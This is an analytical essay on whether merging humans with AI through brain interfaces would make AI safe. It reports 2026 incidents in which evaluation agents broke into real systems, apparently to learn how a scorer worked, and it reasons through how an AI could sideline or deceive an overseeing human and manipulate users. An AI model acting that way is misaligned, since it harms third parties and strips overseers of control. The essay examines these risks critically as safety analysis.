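In 2026 several AI agents went outside their instructions. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal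 safety tests, WSJ reports*.

These incidents show that an AI can work towards something its operators never asked for while doing a task they set. None of the agents had merged with anyone, so the incidents cannot show how a merged agent would behave, but connecting such a system to a brain would bring the problem inside the merged agent. A connected person might notice and stop one slow agent, but the agents in the Hugging Face case exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, a person would need eight days without sleep to look through them.

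### AI as a third layer of the brain

Musk compares the AI's relationship to the cortex with the cortex's relationship to the limbic system, the source of drives such as hunger. Urban's essay for Wait But Why describes what this might be like. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and someone whose AI had solved a problem would likewise say "I got it".

The comparison shows that a part of the mind can have its own inclinations and still belong to the person, but accepting this means giving up the third premise. A merged agent would have conflicting goals, as people do now, and the hope is that the conflict would be no worse than wanting to work and wanting to put it off.

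niplav gives a reason to doubt this, which is that the limbic system is not a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with different goals. A superintelligent AI with its own aims would be exactly that. In Musk's comparison the AI takes the place of the cortex, and human thought takes the place of the limbic system. To see how people might fare, we should therefore look at how the cortex treats the drives beneath it. It often serves them, and whole industries exist to provide food and comfort. But people also take drugs to suppress their appetite, and they use contraception to satisfy a drive while preventing the result for which it evolved. If an AI treated its user's considered wishes in this way, the user might be comfortable but would not be in charge.

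The cortex and limbic system also evolved together in one body, and neither survives without the other. Urban describes the AI layer as a customised system in the cloud, which could keep running after its user died. The company that supplied it could also change it, whereas the cortex has no supplier. Even in the brain, mutual dependence does not guarantee harmony, since addiction can kill a person.

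Another difficulty is that the comparison is about how the AI would feel to its user. Its suggestions might feel like the user's own thoughts whether or not it shared the user's goals, and that feeling could do harm. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) discuss source monitoring, the mental process of tracking where information came from. Someone who remembers that an idea came from a salesman can discount it. If an AI's ideas felt like the user's own, the user would have no reason to check them.

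### How AI already changes its users

The fourth premise is that the human's goals would prevail. Musk told Urban that an AI linked to the will of many people would bring about what they wanted, "because it would be a function of their will". But an AI could be a function of people's will and still act against it, just as heating controlled by a thermostat wired backwards is still a function of the temperature. For the human's goals to prevail, the AI would have to follow human will faithfully, and that will would have to stay independent of the AI.

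Evidence from ordinary chatbots suggests that influence runs both ways. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

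| Human persuader | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, many practised for another eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders.

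In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

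In these experiments, a faster flow of words gave the AI more influence over the person, which is some evidence against Musk's belief that more bandwidth would tie the AI to the person. A brain interface would also let the person reply faster, but deliberate human thought seems to be slow, so the AI would probably gain more than the person.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so the results show how much a chatbot can change people's opinions, not how much it does so in ordinary use. But participants had a single conversation of about 14 minutes, while a merged person would be in contact with the AI all day.

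People also rely on AI for questions that aren't political. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI that always argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the reliable one was no more persuasive, at 38 percent.

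Five conversations may be too few for people to notice a pattern. But many of the questions a merged person would want help with, such as whether to change careers, have no known correct answer to check against, and the results of a decision may take years to appear.

AI can also affect whether people realise that they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, choosing questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the time and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a later one, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 percent to 10 percent but raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying for right answers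 and charging for wrong ones raised the AI group's accuracy to 17 percent, still well below that of people with no AI and no money at stake.

The questions were unusually hard for AI, so these figures don't measure how often AI misleads people in daily life. Several newer models answered most of the questions correctly. But the experiments show that having an answer can make people confident, whether or not it is right. A merged person's sense of having thought something through would therefore be poor evidence that the human part had done the thinking.

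Neither experiment measured values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Who's in Charge?*, which analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for three ways an AI might disempower its user. In their example, a user is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. The AI might mislead the user about what lives there, leaving the user's values intact but resting on false beliefs. It might press the user to rank jobs above nature, and so shift the values themselves. Or it might write a public comment that misstates the user's view, so that the user's action no longer expresses their values.

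Distorted beliefs were the most common severe problem, but severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They were more frequent in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. The researchers could usually judge only the potential for harm, since they rarely saw what users did next. In a few cases, though, users returned to say they regretted sending a message the AI had written for them, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

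Users gave more approval than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. When people wrote about politics with AI help, readers thought them more opinionated, more competent and more privileged than when they wrote alone. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. When the researchers trained the AI to distort less, the writers accepted its text less often. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that writers often do not realise that an AI assistant is influencing them.

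Books and friends change people's goals, and an AI can do so too without being misaligned. A person who learns from an AI that a forest contains rare species has lost nothing. The question is whether people would endorse the change if they knew how it had come about, and often they would. But the fourth premise depends on the human's goals prevailing reliably, and user approval, the most obvious check on this, seems to miss some of the cases that matter.

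### When a machine can write to the brain

All this influence reaches people through their eyes and ears, and they have some practice at resisting it. They can stop reading, ask a friend or sleep on a decision. A device that could change moods or desires directly would leave them with fewer defences. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) considers a brain-connected AI that aims to maximise a measure such as speed or engagement. It might learn to shift its user's moods or choices in ways that raised the score at the user's expense.

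A user whose wishes had changed might not notice, or might explain the change as their own decision. People sometimes defend choices they never made, an effect known as choice blindness. When a device both reads and stimulates the brain, the device and the brain keep affecting each other, which can alter the brain's circuits over time. Deep brain stimulation, already used to treat Parkinson's disease, sends electrical pulses from an implant to structures deep in the brain and can change a patient's mood and impulses as well as their movements. These effects are too crude to give someone a particular goal, but they show that a device can alter what a person feels and wants without going through the senses.

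A device that could change someone's goals would also undermine the first premise. If misalignment is only a conflict between two sets of goals, engineers could end it by changing the AI's goals to match the person's, but the AI could also end it by changing the person's goals to match its own. Only the first of these is what people mean by solving the alignment problem.

### The incentive to sideline the human

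niplav looked for a clear account of how merging would make AI safe and could not find one, so the essay works through some possibilities. A person might rate possible outcomes, and the AI would look for ways to reach the ones rated highest. People might take over the part of the AI most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning. Or a person might be able to overrule whatever the AI decided to do.

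All three are ways of controlling an AI, and a person could use any of them through a keyboard. niplav concludes that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. That might help if people already knew a kind of interaction that made an AI safe, but would otherwise add little.

The connected person's power to overrule the AI creates another difficulty, because an AI with different goals would score better if the person lacked that power. Suppose a plan is worth 100 by the AI's own measure and the person would block it three times in ten. The AI can expect a score of 70. If bypassing the person lowered the score by 5, it could expect 95. The AI could do this without harming anyone, and might only have to keep the important decisions from reaching the person.

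An AI that shared the person's goals would have much less reason to bypass them, since a plan the person would block for good reason would also be bad for the AI's own goals. Merging would therefore be safest with an AI that was already aligned and so didn't need merging to make it safe. niplav's argument assumes that the AI tries to maximise something, and a system without consistent long-term goals might have no incentive to bypass the person. But the people who worry most about superintelligence expect it to be good at pursuing goals, and a merged AI that pursued none would do little to help anyone keep up.

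This objection is weaker against enhancement and emulation, because a person who became superintelligent that way would have no second agent to sideline them. The fourth premise is therefore most likely to hold for those routes, and least likely to hold for the arrangement Musk proposed, in which a person is connected to a separately trained AI.

### What interfaces could add to alignment

A more modest idea is to use brain interfaces to help with alignment instead of replacing it. The philosopher Robert Long explored this in a 2021 post, distinguishing it from using interfaces to enhance people or merge them with AI. Researchers train AI on what people say and choose, which reveals only part of what they think. Half an hour of brain recordings might contain far more information than half an hour of typed answers. A recording might show, for example, that someone approved of a suggestion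 but also found it distasteful. Engineers might even be able to train an AI to think about a question as people do, as well as give the same answer.

Using brain recordings to learn what people value needs a device that only reads, so it avoids the danger of giving an AI write access. Volunteers could provide the recordings without merging with a machine. However, the brain may not keep final goals apart from the plans and habits that serve them. A strong response to money, for example, would not show whether someone wanted money itself or what it could buy. An AI could also know what people value without acting on it. A fraudster may understand a victim's hopes very well, and an AI with bad aims could use the same recordings to become more persuasive. Better data would help engineers describe the goals they want an AI to have, but they would still need a method for giving it those goals.

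Interfaces might also allow closer supervision. niplav suggests that a connected person might follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and spot a bad plan early. This would be useful if the AI's reasoning were visible and the person could judge it. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a bad adviser only when somebody told them the right answers, which a faster connection does not supply. niplav adds that an AI that understood how people inspected it might change what they saw.

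Supervision also works best when the supervisor is independent, which is why auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit. If merging made the AI's thoughts feel like the person's own, the person would lose the independence needed to supervise it. Someone who wants the human to act as a check on the AI therefore has a reason to keep the two separate.

In the most ambitious reply, Gutoreva and colleagues argue that people should treat the person and the AI as one system whose parts regulate each other, rather than treat alignment as the control of an outside system. People would remain responsible for goals and value judgements, while the AI would contribute calculation and pattern recognition. If the two adapted to each other slowly enough, neither would have to impose its goals on the other.

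In a simple model, a person and an AI start with different goals, represented as two points on a line. Every week, the AI moves a fraction *a* of the remaining distance towards the person, and the person moves a fraction *b* of it towards the AI. They end up together at a point *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the way from the person's original goals to the AI's.

| AI moves each week | Person moves each week | Where they meet |
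|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | At the person's original goals |
| 2% | 2% | Halfway |
| 1% | 3% | Three-quarters of the way to the AI's goals |
| 0% | 4% | At the AI's original goals |

In every row, the distance between the two goals shrinks by 4 percent a week, leaving about 12 percent of it after a year. Measuring only the conflict between them would therefore not distinguish the rows. Treating goals as points on a line is a simplification, and a person may have good reasons to change theirs. Still, mutual adaptation can end with the person doing nearly all the adapting. Going slowly does not prevent this, and may even make the change harder to notice.

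Gutoreva and colleagues recognise the danger, which they call cognitive surrender. As safeguards, they recommend that the AI justify its claims, signal when it is uncertain and draw on a range of sources. These requirements are sensible, but building an AI that honestly meets them is part of the alignment problem, and it has to be done before people can safely let the AI regulate their thinking.

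One proposed measure of how closely a person and an AI are coupled is mutual information, which is how much someone could learn about the person's decisions by looking at the AI's. It is the same in both directions, so it can't be used to tell which of them is in control. If the two always make the same choice between two equally likely options, their mutual information is one bit per decision, whether the AI obeys the person or the person obeys the AI.

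The other proposal is to measure how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. Researchers could adapt this to test the fourth premise by asking people to write down what they care about, randomly assigning them assistants with slightly different values, and comparing the groups a year later. If people's values had moved towards those of their assigned assistant, the goals of the combined system would be partly the assistant's.

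## People who do not merge and AI that stays separate

Someone who merged safely with an AI would still share the world with people who had not merged and with AI systems that others built, so the integration claim has to hold for them too.

### AI systems that nobody has merged with

When a person merges with one AI, the others stay separate. A laboratory can still train a model without connecting it to anyone's brain, and other people's implants give it no reason to stop. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions of them. If there were 200 billion agents and every living person merged with a different one, 96 percent of the agents would still be separate.

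Merged people might keep separate AI systems in check, but only if they could match them. Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, estimates that a human brain processes about 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second and that a handheld machine built from single-atom switches could process 10<sup>40</sup>. A person joined to that machine would supply one part in 10<sup>24</sup> of the combined processing. De Garis concludes that merging is pointless because the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure machine.

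His figures assume that engineers would store one bit on each atom by about 2020, and ordinary computers are still far from that. But the argument holds with much smaller numbers. If it takes 20,000 of today's chips to emulate a brain in real time, a person connected to a million chips would supply only about 2 percent of the processing.

Even if the human brain did only a small share of a hybrid's processing, the hybrid could still pursue its owner's goals if the machine part reliably carried out the owner's decisions. Sotala and Valpola, in *Coalescing minds* (2012), also consider an artificial extension that works like the brain and gradually integrates with it. Such an extension might preserve the person's values better than a link to an alien program would.

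The harder problem is that the human part would put a hybrid at a disadvantage. In the earlier speed calculation, a small human share of a task took up nearly all the time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists other advantages of a fully digital system. Its owner can copy it along with everything it has learned, or move it to another computer, and it can take in several books in seconds. The owner of a hybrid could copy only the machine part. Competition would therefore favor leaving the human part out. This could happen gradually, and Bostrom has speculated that people might hand over one skill after another to unconscious modules until they no longer experienced anything.

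People have one lasting advantage if they make different mistakes from machines. The Conversation describes a hypothetical airport guard whose implant scans thousands of faces. Altering less than 1 percent of a picture can make some image-recognition systems mistake a person for a bicycle, an error the guard would notice. An employer has a reason to keep the guard as long as a second machine cannot catch the same errors more cheaply.

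Implants are also unlikely to arrive soon enough for most people to keep pace with AI. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 500-fold by late 2029, the earliest that Neuralink is likely to be selling its device in the United States. Even at 100 million operations a year, it would take 80 years to give everyone alive an implant. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2001 that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

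### People who cannot or will not merge

Vinge worried that amplified humans would form a "sinister elite", and hoped that a mind built from nothing might be kinder. Agüera y Arcas gives that hope some support in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, where he argues that AI agents are not fellow apes competing for status and have no reason to take anyone's food or partner. But he says they can imitate jealous and controlling behaviour, because they have learned to model people. A language model trained on human writing is not built from nothing, so Vinge's hope applies less to today's AI than to the machines he had in mind.

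The best outcome Vinge could imagine for people who stayed unaltered was kind treatment, perhaps with the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". They would then depend entirely on the goodwill of the minds that maintained that appearance.

Cost would help decide who merged first, and people who had to wait might not catch up. Advocates can reply that mobile phones were once expensive too. But if the machine part improved as fast as the length of tasks that AI can complete has recently grown, someone who could afford only a two-year-old version would be six doublings behind, a factor of 64. Early buyers might also own most valuable assets by the time the price fell.

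Other people would refuse for reasons of health, religion or distrust. De Garis expects such refusals to dominate world politics later this century. He predicts a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to prevent it. A third group, the "Cyborgs", hope to become such machines themselves. Some of them make a version of the integration claim, that if everyone did this, the other two groups would have nothing to fight about. De Garis replies that Terrans would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and a machine, and would be horrified to see their own children become either. He argues that a growing number of cyborgs would make the Terrans attack sooner.

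He predicts billions of deaths by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which is very weak evidence. His reply to the Cyborgs does not depend on that prediction, though. Merging can end the division between humans and AI only if everyone merges, and some people would merge only if forced.

People who did merge would depend on whoever supplied and updated the machine part. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When NeuroVista, the company behind it, ran out of money, she tried to buy the device but had to have it removed, as MIT Technology Review reported in *A brain implant changed her life. Then it was removed against her will* (2023). Her implant only recorded brain activity, but the supplier of a device that also stimulated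 the brain could alter the user's brain activity as well as take the device away.

This weakens Musk's argument that giving AI to everyone would prevent a dictatorship. People with independent AIs might keep one another in check, but if all the AIs ran the same company's software, a single update could change everyone's behaviour.

A government could use the same power to entrench itself. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observe that even totalitarian states have needed human security forces, whose members can refuse orders. A regime could require its officers to have implants, look for signs of disloyalty and, if the devices could write to the brain, try to suppress it. Opponents of a dictator often survive by hiding their views until enough others are ready to act, which such implants would make much harder. Present implants decode deliberate attempts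 to move or speak, so they could not expose a secret opinion, but a police force willing to punish innocent people could act on a very crude signal.

Some laws already protect neural data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. In 2024, Colorado's House Bill 24-1058 and California's Senate Bill 1223 added neural data to the sensitive information covered by state privacy law. Colorado's law covers only neural data that companies use, or intend to use, to identify people.

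The two American laws govern what a company may do with information it has read from someone's nervous system. They would not stop a supplier from changing how an implant behaves, raising the price of its software or ending support. They also offer little protection from a government that wants the data. Chile's wording is broader, but courts have barely begun to apply it.

### People and machines as one developing whole

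Others think it makes little sense to divide people into merged and unmerged, because people and machines already form one developing system. Vinge drew on the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that cooperation between species is a major force in evolution. She also pictured the living world as a data processor, and Vinge thought the internet was coming to resemble that picture, but running a million times faster and with people among its parts.

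Agüera y Arcas, who works at Google, regards AI as the latest of the major evolutionary transitions, such as the one in which simple microbes joined to form complex cells. In these transitions, things that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce only as a whole. They divide up the work and develop a new way of storing and passing on information. He thinks city life already shares many of these features. If a nuclear explosion in space destroyed electronics across the United States, supply chains would fail and a great many people would die, while the Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Amazon, would hardly notice.

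He argues that AI depends on people and their farms even more than people do. Asking whether humans or AI will be in charge may therefore be like asking whether farmers control wheat or the reverse.

Evans and colleagues apply this view to the intelligence explosion. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from language, writing and institutions, and did not require better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they supported. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from shifting groups of people and AIs, and they want institutions to keep these groups safe. A courtroom works because the roles of judge and lawyer constrain whoever fills them. Similarly, an AI in a government labour department could check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

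The economist Glen Weyl says in the Harvard Gazette's *rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that digital systems become dangerous when designers separate them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that keeps them stable.

This view requires no brain surgery and leaves nobody out. It also corrects the picture of a single machine that becomes superintelligent alone. But it relies on people and AI continuing to need each other, and the biological comparison does not guarantee that they will.

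In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) explains that humans and AI would become one evolutionary individual only if the combination reproduced and passed on its traits as a unit. Today's language models do not meet this condition. Companies retrain and update them, which affects how people live but does not make humans and AI a single individual. Rainey also describes cancers that began as an animal's own cells and now spread between Tasmanian devils, evolving as separate lineages at their hosts' expense. These cancers show that something can come from within a living system, depend on it and still harm it. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, a Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology article on Rainey's earlier work with Michael Hochberg, says that the outcome for humans and AI depends on governance.

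Agüera y Arcas is more optimistic. In *What Is Intelligence?*, a published conversation with Bratton, he points out that bacteria still flourish long after complex cells appeared, and he calls the fear of replacement "dominance-hierarchy thinking". He concedes that evolution has also involved mass die-offs. Even without a die-off, the members of a surviving species may live badly. In his Antikythera chapter, he observes that nobody considers battery chickens big winners just because there are so many of them.

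### Institutions that stop needing people

Vinge's essay cites the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with such powerful technology might decide they no longer need citizens. Kulveit and colleagues describe in detail how something like this could happen without any AI rebelling.

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on human work and thought may give people more influence than these open acts do. About 60 percent of America's GDP goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so businesses need people as workers and customers. States need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, much of this dependence will disappear. Institutions could then drift away from what people want, even if each AI did exactly what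 its operator asked.

States funded mainly by oil are a partial precedent, since they can be less responsive to their citizens. Suppose taxes on wages provide 80 percent of a government's revenue. A strike by a quarter of the workforce would then cost it 20 percent of its revenue. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies instead, and wage taxes provided only 4 percent, the same strike would cost it 1 percent.

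Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Culture could change in the same way. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, which limited the damage they could do, but AI systems could pass ideas to one another without that limit.

Taxing AI to support people who have lost their jobs can make another part of the problem worse, because those people become dependent on the state just as it stops needing them. Agüera y Arcas discusses a basic income as an answer to mass unemployment and mentions the payments that Saudi Arabia began making to its citizens in 2017. Saudi Arabia is an oil monarchy, so the example supports both the case for a basic income and the concern about dependence. A state that has another source of income can afford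 to look after its citizens without giving them power.

Merging would protect people's bargaining power only if it made them more useful than AI alone. If the human part of a hybrid contributed almost nothing, as de Garis expects, employers and governments would need only the machine part.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats technology as if it developed by itself and people as if they would let it happen. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but none that would hold it back. People act on what they expect, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes customers to empty a sound bank. Fear of losing control could therefore lead to political movements, bans or open conflict long before control was gone. He calls such a break in society a "social singularity", which could happen without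 an intelligence explosion.

Jedlička is right that the decline need not be smooth, but his criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate to stop it. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They also expect AI to make surveillance and policing more effective, which would weaken protest. Resistance would therefore have to come early, and it might not be peaceful, as in de Garis's war, which is an extreme example of a social singularity.

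Another reply is that Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a state gains income that does not come from its citizens. But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, army and ministries, so its experience cannot show what would happen if AI did that work as well.

Evans and colleagues say that humans will remain in the loop, but they do not explain what would keep them there once they slow things down. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for this. They suggest starting with measurement, for example by tracking the shares of GDP and major corporate decisions that come from AI.

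### Conflicts among people

Many of the conflicts above are between people, but describing the danger as AI against humans treats humanity as one side. Suppliers have power over users, and governments have power over citizens. Agüera y Arcas recalls the Luddites, the English workers who smashed factory machines in the 1810s. They had helped develop those machines and did not object to technology itself, but the factory owners found it more profitable to dismiss as many workers as they could. The important question was who would control the machines and share in the gains, and it would matter just as much if AI obeyed its owners perfectly.

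Treating people and AI as one system has the opposite problem, because it can hide what happens to the people. The figures below are invented to illustrate two possible futures that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but lose influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs.

| | Total output | Share going to people | Amount going to people |
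|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Relative disempowerment | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Absolute disempowerment | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |

Output is twenty times today's level in both futures, so society does equally well in each if people and machines are measured as a single system. But people are twice as rich in one future and have lost more than half their income in the other, a difference that is visible only when people are counted separately from machines.
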